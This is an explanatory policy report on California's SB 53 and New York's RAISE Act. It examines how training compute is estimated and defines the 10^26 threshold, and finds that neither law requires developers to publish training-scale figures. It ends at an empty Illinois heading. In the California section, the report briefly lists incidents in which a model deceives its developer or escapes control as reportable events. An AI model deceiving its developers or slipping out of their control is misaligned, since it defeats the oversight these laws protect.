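# What California's and New York's frontier AI laws make public about training scale

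## Training compute and the two state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require companies that build the largest AI models to publish how they assess and limit their models' most serious risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define the largest models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26.

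### What the number counts

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train it, engineers run text and other data through the model on thousands of chips at once, and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the model's output closer to the data. All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Each operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating point is the usual format in which computers store fractional numbers). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

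FLOP/s, unlike FLOP, measures speed, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP, so reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would take more than half a million of them.

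When a developer does not publish the total, outsiders can work it out from other facts about the training run. The usual method, which appears in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

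Chip makers publish each chip's peak speed, but no large training run reaches it because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips over the network, and engineers cannot divide every task evenly among them. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% of peak speed for large language models.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second (close to the figure for Nvidia's H100), performs 3×10^19 operations per second at 30% of peak. At that speed, a training run passes the legal threshold of 10^26 operations after about 39 days and reaches about 2.6×10^26 after 100 days. At 50% of peak, it passes the threshold after 23 days and reaches 4.3×10^26 after 100 days. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run then known, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations.

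A second method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For a language model of the common transformer design, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are words and pieces of words, counted again each time the data is reused. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model, and about four more to work backward and calculate the adjustments. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

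The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the developer has disclosed. Epoch AI says in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, that it prefers the second method when it has the details, because that method doesn't require guessing the share of peak. It considers a figure accurate to within a factor of 3 when the developer has reported the compute directly or given every input to the formula. When Epoch AI has to work from plausible ranges for the chips and the training time, the margin grows to a factor of about 31 in either direction, which is often too wide to determine whether a model is above or below 10^26.

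Sources also differ on which operations to count. Developers usually train a model on a large, general body of data first (pre-training), then refine it with smaller, more specialized rounds, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a program rewards good results. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, reasoning that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and that developers and their customers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring. They wrote before the first reasoning models, whose developers rely much more on reinforcement learning. California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column, so a company's lawyers and an outside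 researcher could correctly arrive at different totals for the same model.

### Why outsiders want it

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks developers to report training compute routinely, mainly so that researchers can tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. If two companies release equally capable models and one used a tenth of the compute, that company has found a better method, but outsiders can't tell without both figures. Forecasters also use training compute figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling about every five months. A separate Epoch AI analysis breaks the growth in leading models' training compute into the terms of the formula above. Each year, chips became about 1.4 times as fast, developers used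 about 1.7 times as many of them, and training runs lasted about 1.5 times as long.

Regulators want the number for more practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, that it is easy to calculate, and that it rises with the cost of the run, so a threshold spares small companies. They also call it a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, which tends to give the model more abilities and make it more dangerous, but each of these links is loose. They advise using a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

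President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 followed this pattern, requiring developers to notify the federal government above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission above 10^25. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined threshold rules in the EU, the United States and a third jurisdiction, and found that all of them relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

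That gives a published number a third use, checking whom the laws cover. Researchers can already count the models above a given threshold, as Epoch AI does, but the count relies on estimates and includes only models that developers have announced. California's legislators evidently saw this problem, because SB 53 requires the state agency that reviews its definitions to consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model is covered.

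### The other figures a developer could publish

Training compute is one of several numbers that describe how big a training run was. Each of the following is a training-scale figure.

| Figure | What it measures | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total operations, in FLOP | Compare it directly with 10^26 |
| Parameters | Adjustable numbers in the model | Estimate compute, given the tokens |
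| Training tokens | Amount of data that went through the model | Estimate compute, given the parameters |
| Chips | Type and number | Work out the cluster's peak speed |
| Training time | Days or months of training | Estimate compute, given the chips |
| Training cost | Money spent on the run | Estimate chip-hours from rental prices |
| Training energy | Electricity, usually in kilowatt-hours | Estimate chip-hours from power per chip |

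The last two, cost and energy, are weaker evidence than the rest. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming an H100 rented for $1.80 an hour and leaving out staff and experiments. At the same hourly price, a 10^26 run on the 100,000-chip cluster above, at 30% of peak, would cost about $167 million. Energy estimates rest on similar assumptions. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, then adds 8% (for 2025) for cooling and other building overhead. With those adjustments, 100,000 chips of 700 watts draw about 138 megawatts, and a 100-day run at full power uses about 330 million kilowatt-hours. Estimating compute from a published energy figure means reversing each of those steps and also guessing what share of peak performance the chips reached.

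Developers have published such figures voluntarily, but less often recently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Its questions on resources cover most of the figures in the table and a few more, such as carbon emissions, water use and the compute used for experiments as well as for the final run. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The index changed its questions and some of its companies between those years, so the averages are not directly comparable, but most of the companies in both editions scored lower. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies were least open. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed 6×10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its model in 2024, but neither figure in 2025. The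 2025 index was published in December, weeks before SB 53 came into force, so its scores describe what companies chose to disclose when no state law on frontier models applied to them.

### The two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Since the amendment, the two laws have had almost identical definitions, as shown in AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill, *S. 8828*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.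 A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments.

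A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but not a framework. If a company with $5 billion in revenue controls that start-up, the parent's revenue counts and the start-up must publish both. A company whose largest model took 9×10^25 operations doesn't have to publish either document, however capable the model is. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, months before it has a model to release.

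In each of these cases the developer calculates its own training compute. The public may learn whether the total exceeded the threshold, since New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it. They must register by 1 January 2027, and registration was already open in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A listing would show that the company has trained, or has started to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, but it would not distinguish a run of 1.1×10^26 operations from one a hundred times larger. A published framework is even weaker evidence of training scale, because the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily before either law existed.

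Both laws depend on a number that each developer has to know about its own models. The question is whether the documents that the laws require make public that number or any other figure in the table above.

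## California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models based on their training compute, but it does not require developers to publish that compute or any other training-scale figure. Its publication duties concern what a model is for and how dangerous it might be. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, these duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which sets out the transparency report and the frontier AI framework.

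### What developers must publish

A frontier developer must have the transparency report on its website by the time it deploys the model. The report has seven compulsory items:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

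Most developers could fit all of this on half a page. Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

The framework describes a developer's general methods and must cover ten topics. The table pairs each topic with the information the transparency report gives about an individual model. The pairing is approximate because the summary of "other steps" could cover almost any topic.

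| Framework topic | Closest item in the transparency report |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | None |
| 2. Thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| 3. Safeguards applied after those assessments | Other steps |
| 4. Review of assessments and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use | Other steps |
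| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Extent of third-party involvement |
| 6. Updates to the framework, and how the developer decides that it has substantially modified a model | None |
| 7. Cybersecurity for the parameters of unreleased models | Other steps |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | None |
| 9. Internal governance | Other steps |
| 10. Risk from the developer's own use of its models | None |

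The thresholds in topic 2 are for capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a developer can describe them without mentioning compute. Topic 6 is more closely related to training scale. A developer might say, for example, that it treats a model as substantially modified once further training adds 10% to the model's total training operations. That would disclose a ratio but not the total. The developer could equally base its definition on test scores or its staff's judgment.

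SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that a company deploys, which means making them available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations, use it only in-house, and never publish a report on it. In its framework, the company would have to explain how it manages the risks of internal use, but would not have to name the model or disclose that it exists.

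A transparency report can still be indirect evidence of scale. The law requires one only for frontier models, so a required report means that the model's training took more than 10^26 operations. But the developer does not have to say that the report is required or that the model is a frontier model. It can include the required items in a longer system card, and it may also publish the same kind of card for a smaller model. Readers can draw the inference only when the developer tells them that the law applies.

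A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the Legislative Counsel's digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

### How the law counts operations

SB 53 counts later training together with the original run, so a model can pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in stages. If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, and the law covers the model even though neither stage reached the threshold. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, also reads the rule as covering cumulative compute.

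The total carries over from one version to the next. If the developer in the example releases the model after pre-training, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for that release, but it must publish one when it releases the version trained with reinforcement learning. A later update of only 10^24 operations brings the total to 1.11×10^26, so the updated model is still a frontier model. It needs a new report only if the update is a substantial modification, and a large developer explains in its framework how it decides that.

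SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, handled later training differently. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the version before the committee that June, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. A separate threshold of 3×10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The pre-trained model in the example was below the main threshold, so the fine-tuning clause would not have applied to its successor, a gap that a single running total closes.

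The rule does not mention failed experiments, or the operations a developer uses to run one model in order to write training data for another, so it is unclear whether these count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, had warned that synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) complicate the accounting. Suppose a developer uses 4×10^25 operations to generate text with an older model and 7×10^25 to train a new model on that text. The new model's total is 7×10^25 if only the second step counts, and 1.1×10^26 if both do. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish its total or its method, so the public would not know which way the developer had counted. The rule is even harder to apply when one company modifies a model that another company trained.

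### Redactions, false statements and voluntary disclosure

Developers may redact documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

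A developer is therefore better off omitting its training compute than redacting it. If it publishes a full risk assessment with the compute figure redacted, it normally has to say that it removed a figure, perhaps as a trade secret, so readers at least know that the original included one. If it publishes only the summary that the law requires and leaves compute out, it has nothing to redact or explain. It also doesn't have to keep a record, because the five-year rule applies only to redacted information.

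Industry groups objected even to requiring developers to explain their redactions. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, reproduces a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups argued that the bill should not require developers to disclose any information containing trade secrets in the first place. The law already does not require developers to disclose training-scale figures that contain trade secrets.

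The ban on false statements covers only certain subjects. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

If a large developer said it trained a model with 6×10^25 operations when the true figure was 2×10^26, the false statement alone would probably fall outside the ban because it concerns the model's size. It would fall within the ban if the developer cited the figure as proof that the model was too small to be dangerous, or to explain why it had skipped tests that it promised in its framework for every model above a certain amount of compute. An honest disagreement about whether synthetic data counts toward the total would probably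 qualify for the good-faith exemption.

If the developer in this example used the false figure to treat the model as exempt, it would also break the law by not publishing a transparency report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary for senators before their final vote, gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation and mentions it only for large frontier developers. That maximum is about 1.4% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a 10^26 run in 2024.

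Under the law, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. This applies to the disclosures "described in this subdivision", meaning the contents of the transparency report. Read literally, the provision encourages better risk summaries and does not mention training compute. Even on a broader reading, it would depend on what the industry regards as best practice, and companies are unusually secretive about training compute.

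### What goes only to the state

Developers must send some information to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing it. Large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the office in writing. Gluck's chart describes this in one place as a publication requirement, but the enacted law makes the summaries confidential and limits access to staff with a specific need to see them.

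Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

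California therefore doesn't require developers to report training compute either, though a developer might include the figure in an internal-use summary. The summaries show the office which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, but the office cannot use them to check a company's compute count.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot get them through a records request. It also exempts reports that employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents make to the state about a danger or a violation. This exemption would apply, for example, if one of these employees told the attorney general that the company had undercounted its training compute to avoid publishing a transparency report.

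From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it will not include the internal-use summaries. The attorney general will produce a similar yearly report on employee disclosures. Neither report is likely to contain a training-scale figure, and if one did, readers could not tell which model it described.

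### How the bill took shape

SB 1047 would not have made training compute public either. It would have required developers to write safety protocols, file copies with a new state division, and certify their compliance each year. However, two of its provisions could have given the state evidence about training scale.

One of them applied to companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years for the state to inspect. The bill defined a large cluster as one with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. The other provision set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to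 30% for later ones, so a court would have needed to know that cost. SB 53 contains neither provision.

In his veto message, which the committee's 2025 analyses quote, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to study the question. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released its final report on 17 June.

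*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names five areas in which developers should be more open: data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. It focuses on areas where companies were secretive and the case for openness was clear, relying heavily on the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. On average, developers scored 32% on data sourcing, 47% on risks, 31% on safeguards and 15% on downstream impact. Training compute is not among the five areas, although the index covers it too.

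Compute appears instead in the report's chapter on which developers a law should cover. Like Heim and Koessler, the authors recommend it only as a first filter. They also warn that outsiders may be unable to check a developer's training compute without monitoring the computers it uses. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and many concluded they had nothing to report. Outsiders could at least have compared a published figure with their own estimates, but the authors do not propose one.

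The report's tests for disclosure rules would not have ruled out a requirement to publish training compute. The report notes that US courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is modest. A count of operations fits that description fairly well, and developers already estimate it when they plan a training run. Trade secrecy is the stronger objection. The report favors publishing information that competitors already know, and suggests that companies could give more sensitive commercial information to the government in confidence. By that reasoning, a developer that wanted to keep its training compute secret from competitors could have reported it privately to the state, but SB 53 does not require this either.

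The bill that became SB 53 originally contained none of these publication duties. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records its introduction on 7 January 2025 and a 37–0 Senate vote on 28 May. At that stage the bill covered whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, added the transparency requirements on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a newsletter article from that week, suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead.

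A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July, lists what that version of the bill would have required, and the list does not include a training-scale figure. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested for catastrophic risk, how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and how they protected their models from theft, among other subjects. Their transparency reports would have included the results of risk assessments, how much time outside evaluators had with the model, and the developer's reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use.

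The committee's amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, report whether a model had crossed them, and name the models their protocol covered. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their protocols.

The committee also added the rule for counting operations and deleted a legislative finding that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier. The working group had criticized compute as a sole threshold, and the committee responded by adding a second condition, that a developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue. This reduced the law's reliance on compute but did not help outsiders verify compute. Both of the committee's analyses quote a working group passage on other measures of scale that the European Union's AI Act lets its regulator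 consider, including a model's parameters, dataset size, training time and cost, and energy use. The passage is about deciding which models a law should cover, and the committee used it only for that purpose.

Amendments after July made the bill much narrower. According to the committee's September analysis, they were meant to address opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, moved the internal-use assessments from public websites to confidential filings, and replaced the detailed contents of the transparency report with summaries. They also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements made in good faith, and dropped the developer's reasons for releasing a model from the list of required disclosures. The analysis's list of the main changes since July does not include the removal of a requirement to publish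 training compute. Neither July text contained such a requirement, so it appears that no one proposed one and then gave it up in the negotiations.

One of these cuts made the transparency reports slightly more informative about scale. The July bill covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models, including small ones, so a compulsory report would have shown only that the company had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The final law covers only models above that threshold. The Assembly passed the final bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day.

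The supporters' letters suggest that compute never came up because the bill turned existing practice into law. The organizations sponsoring the bill told senators that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, and that some of them mirrored parts of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Those practices were publishing safety frameworks and system cards, which by 2025 rarely included training compute.

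## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. That version used both the cost of training and the number of operations to decide whom the law covered. A rewrite in March 2026 dropped the cost tests and adopted California's definitions and report contents. New York still goes further than California by publishing a list of the large developers that register with it and letting its regulator write new disclosure rules, which could affect what the public learns about training scale. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly audits.

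### The cost tests of 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. It also counted a smaller model distilled from one of these as a frontier model if the smaller model's own compute cost was above $5 million. The duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

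The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run alone, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries. Developers would have calculated it themselves using the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, even if they owned their chips. This would have made the figure easier to convert into computing time than a cost that a company defines for itself. For example, a compute cost of $250 million at $1.80 per chip-hour means about 139 million chip-hours. With chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that is 1.5×10^26 operations at 30% of peak and 2.5×10^26 at 50%.

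However, the bill did not require developers to publish their compute cost. They had to publish a safety and security protocol, which described their protections against serious harm, their cybersecurity and their testing procedures, and assigned senior staff to oversee compliance. State officials could ask to see the protocol with almost no redactions, but compute cost was not part of it. The records that developers had to keep concerned safety tests and their results. At most, the cost tests would have given the public a lower bound, because anyone who knew that the law covered a developer would have known that it had spent more than $100 million on compute at market prices.

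The cost test would have added little to the 10^26 threshold at first. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, then $100 million pays for about 1.4×10^26. If the chips reach only 30% of peak speed, the same run costs about $167 million, and every model above the compute threshold also passes the cost test. The test would have become more informative as computing got cheaper. At half the hourly price, $100 million pays for about 2.9×10^26 operations on Heim and Koessler's assumptions, so a covered model would have had to be at least that large, and the law would have covered fewer models.

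The $100 million test for total spending would have revealed nothing more about most developers, because training a single undistilled frontier model already cost that much. The test mattered for a company that had only distilled other companies' frontier models. If such a company spent $8 million on each distilled model, its thirteenth would have made it a large developer.

The $5 million rule would have made some information about smaller models public. Under the same two sets of assumptions, $5 million buys between 3×10^24 and 7×10^24 operations, far below the legal threshold. If a developer had acknowledged that the law covered a distilled model, readers would have learned roughly the minimum compute needed to train it, and that the developer had made it from a frontier model. The current law does not require developers to publish anything that would show either fact.

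The June version also barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required. A developer that knowingly put a false compute figure in its protocol would have broken the law even if the figure had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The rewrite replaced this ban with California's narrower one.

### The March 2026 rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the June text with the rewrite published by the New York State Senate (2026).

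| | Passed in June 2025 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same, including the developer's later training |
| Cost test for a model | More than $100 million | None |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |
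| Documents for the public | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework and transparency reports |
| Public list of developers | None | Large developers that have filed with the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new test for a large developer depends on the company's revenue instead of its spending on training. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that spends $300 million on a run of 2×10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the June version and would have had to publish a protocol. Under the rewrite, it has to publish only the basic transparency report. The June version would not have covered a company with $2 billion in revenue whose only large run took 1.1×10^26 operations and cost $80 million, but the rewrite gives that company the full set of duties.

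The legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" by frontier developers were necessary. Training compute would fit that description, but the rewritten act doesn't require developers to disclose it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. The rule on redactions is also the same. New York leaves out California's sentence encouraging developers to disclose more than the minimum. A transparency report that satisfies California should therefore satisfy New York without any new information about training.

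New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish a transparency report faces no fine under that provision.

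### A public list of large developers

The main addition is section 1428 of the General Business Law. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of that section, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
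- its principal address and the address of each New York office
- its owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a private company and anyone who held such a stake in the past five years (for a public company, only owners of 50% or more)
- three points of contact for government inquiries

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information.

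None of these items describes a model. The office that administers the law must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A listed company accepts that it is above the threshold, but the list does not show which of its released models passed the threshold, or whether any did, because the frontier model could be one that the company is still training.

Companies well below the threshold have little reason to register, since registration brings fees and regular dealings with a regulator. A company close to the threshold might register to be safe, especially if its lawyers can't tell whether the operations used for synthetic data count. The list would be most informative about a wealthy company that has never announced a model of this size. If its name appeared in mid-2027, competitors could infer that it had begun a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations.

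A company's absence from the list is harder to interpret. The company might have trained only smaller models, earned less than $500 million in the previous year, kept its frontier models out of New York, or broken the law by not filing. The start-up with the $300 million training run would also be absent, even though it trained a frontier model.

The state might be able to publish more than names, because Section 1428 bars contact details from the published list but not owners or addresses. The law's exemptions to New York's Freedom of Information Law cover incident reports and developers' assessments of risk from internal use, but not disclosure statements, so a journalist could request a company's statement. The statement would contain nothing about training as long as the form asks only for the items above.

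### How the state could ask for compute

Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office," so the office could add a question about the training compute of the developer's largest model. Developers would probably object less if the office asked for a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations. If the office treated a larger model as a material change to the statement, it would learn about growth in training scale without waiting for the two-year renewal.

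A developer could object that everything else on the form identifies the company and its owners, and that a question about its models goes beyond what the legislature intended. Even if the office won that argument, the answers would go to the state, not directly to the public. The office could try to publish them with the list, or someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Law, but that law has its own exception for trade secrets. Developers who keep their compute secret from competitors would almost certainly claim it.

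Section 1429 offers a more direct way to make information public. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) says the office may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed" and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives its agency no comparable general power. New York's office could use this power to propose a rule requiring large developers to state, in each transparency report, how many operations they used to train the model.

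The case for such a rule would rest on the legislature's finding that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. A published count would also let outsiders question a developer's claim about which of its models the law covers. The strongest legal objection is that the law authorizes the office to "consider" new requirements, which might mean that it can impose them or only that it can study them. The law's examples are information about what follows a safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. All concern safety practices, although the list is expressly open-ended.

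The office would also have to decide how to treat trade secrets. The law lets developers redact the frameworks and transparency reports they publish under section 1421. If the office added compute to the transparency report, developers could redact the number as long as they acknowledged doing so. If the office created a separate publication duty, it would have to decide whether to allow redactions.

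Politics could limit the office as much as the law does. Hochul sought the rewrite to bring New York into line with California, and a New York rule on compute would make the two states' laws differ again. It might also give the federal government another reason to challenge New York's law. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard," and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws likely targets. But the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has a reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity, according to Jones Walker, a law firm. Hochul has also said that the state could require further safeguards, including an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), though requiring one would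 not make public how much compute went into a model.

### New York's preparations

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee in September 2026 and opened the registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post published two days later, reported that the portal was behind a login and that the state's announcement named no companies. The public therefore could not see whether the form asked for anything beyond the items in the statute. The duty to publish the list and the power to make rules both begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes, which covered the launch a week later, mentions a proposed rule.

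The state also hasn't explained yet how it will divide the office's costs among large developers. The law requires them to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could charge every developer the same amount, or charge in proportion to revenue, which each company has to calculate anyway to know whether the law covers it. It could also charge in proportion to training compute. Developers would then have to report their compute to the state, and anyone who saw the bills could work out the ratios between companies' compute. Charging by compute seems unlikely, since revenue is easier to audit and companies guard it less closely.

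Enforcement could also make figures public. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November, and Cristy Phillips will lead it, according to EconoTimes. If a company denied that it was a frontier developer and James sued, they would have to argue over how many operations the company had used, and a court filing might include the number. The company would presumably ask the judge to seal that filing.

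Large developers must also send the office the same confidential internal-use summaries as in California. The office may share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) suggests that states could exchange such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. If a summary mentioned training compute, sharing it would let more officials see that information, but the public still would not see it.

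From 1 January 2028, the office must send a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must include anonymized information about safety incidents, any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any recommended changes to the law. The office could therefore report, for example, that ten developers had registered and that their largest models ranged from 2×10^26 to 3×10^27 operations, if it had collected those figures. It could also recommend that the legislature require developers to publish them. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, but a range covering ten companies would be easier to justify under that rule than a figure for one. The law does not expressly require the office to publish the report.

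### Illinois and its audits

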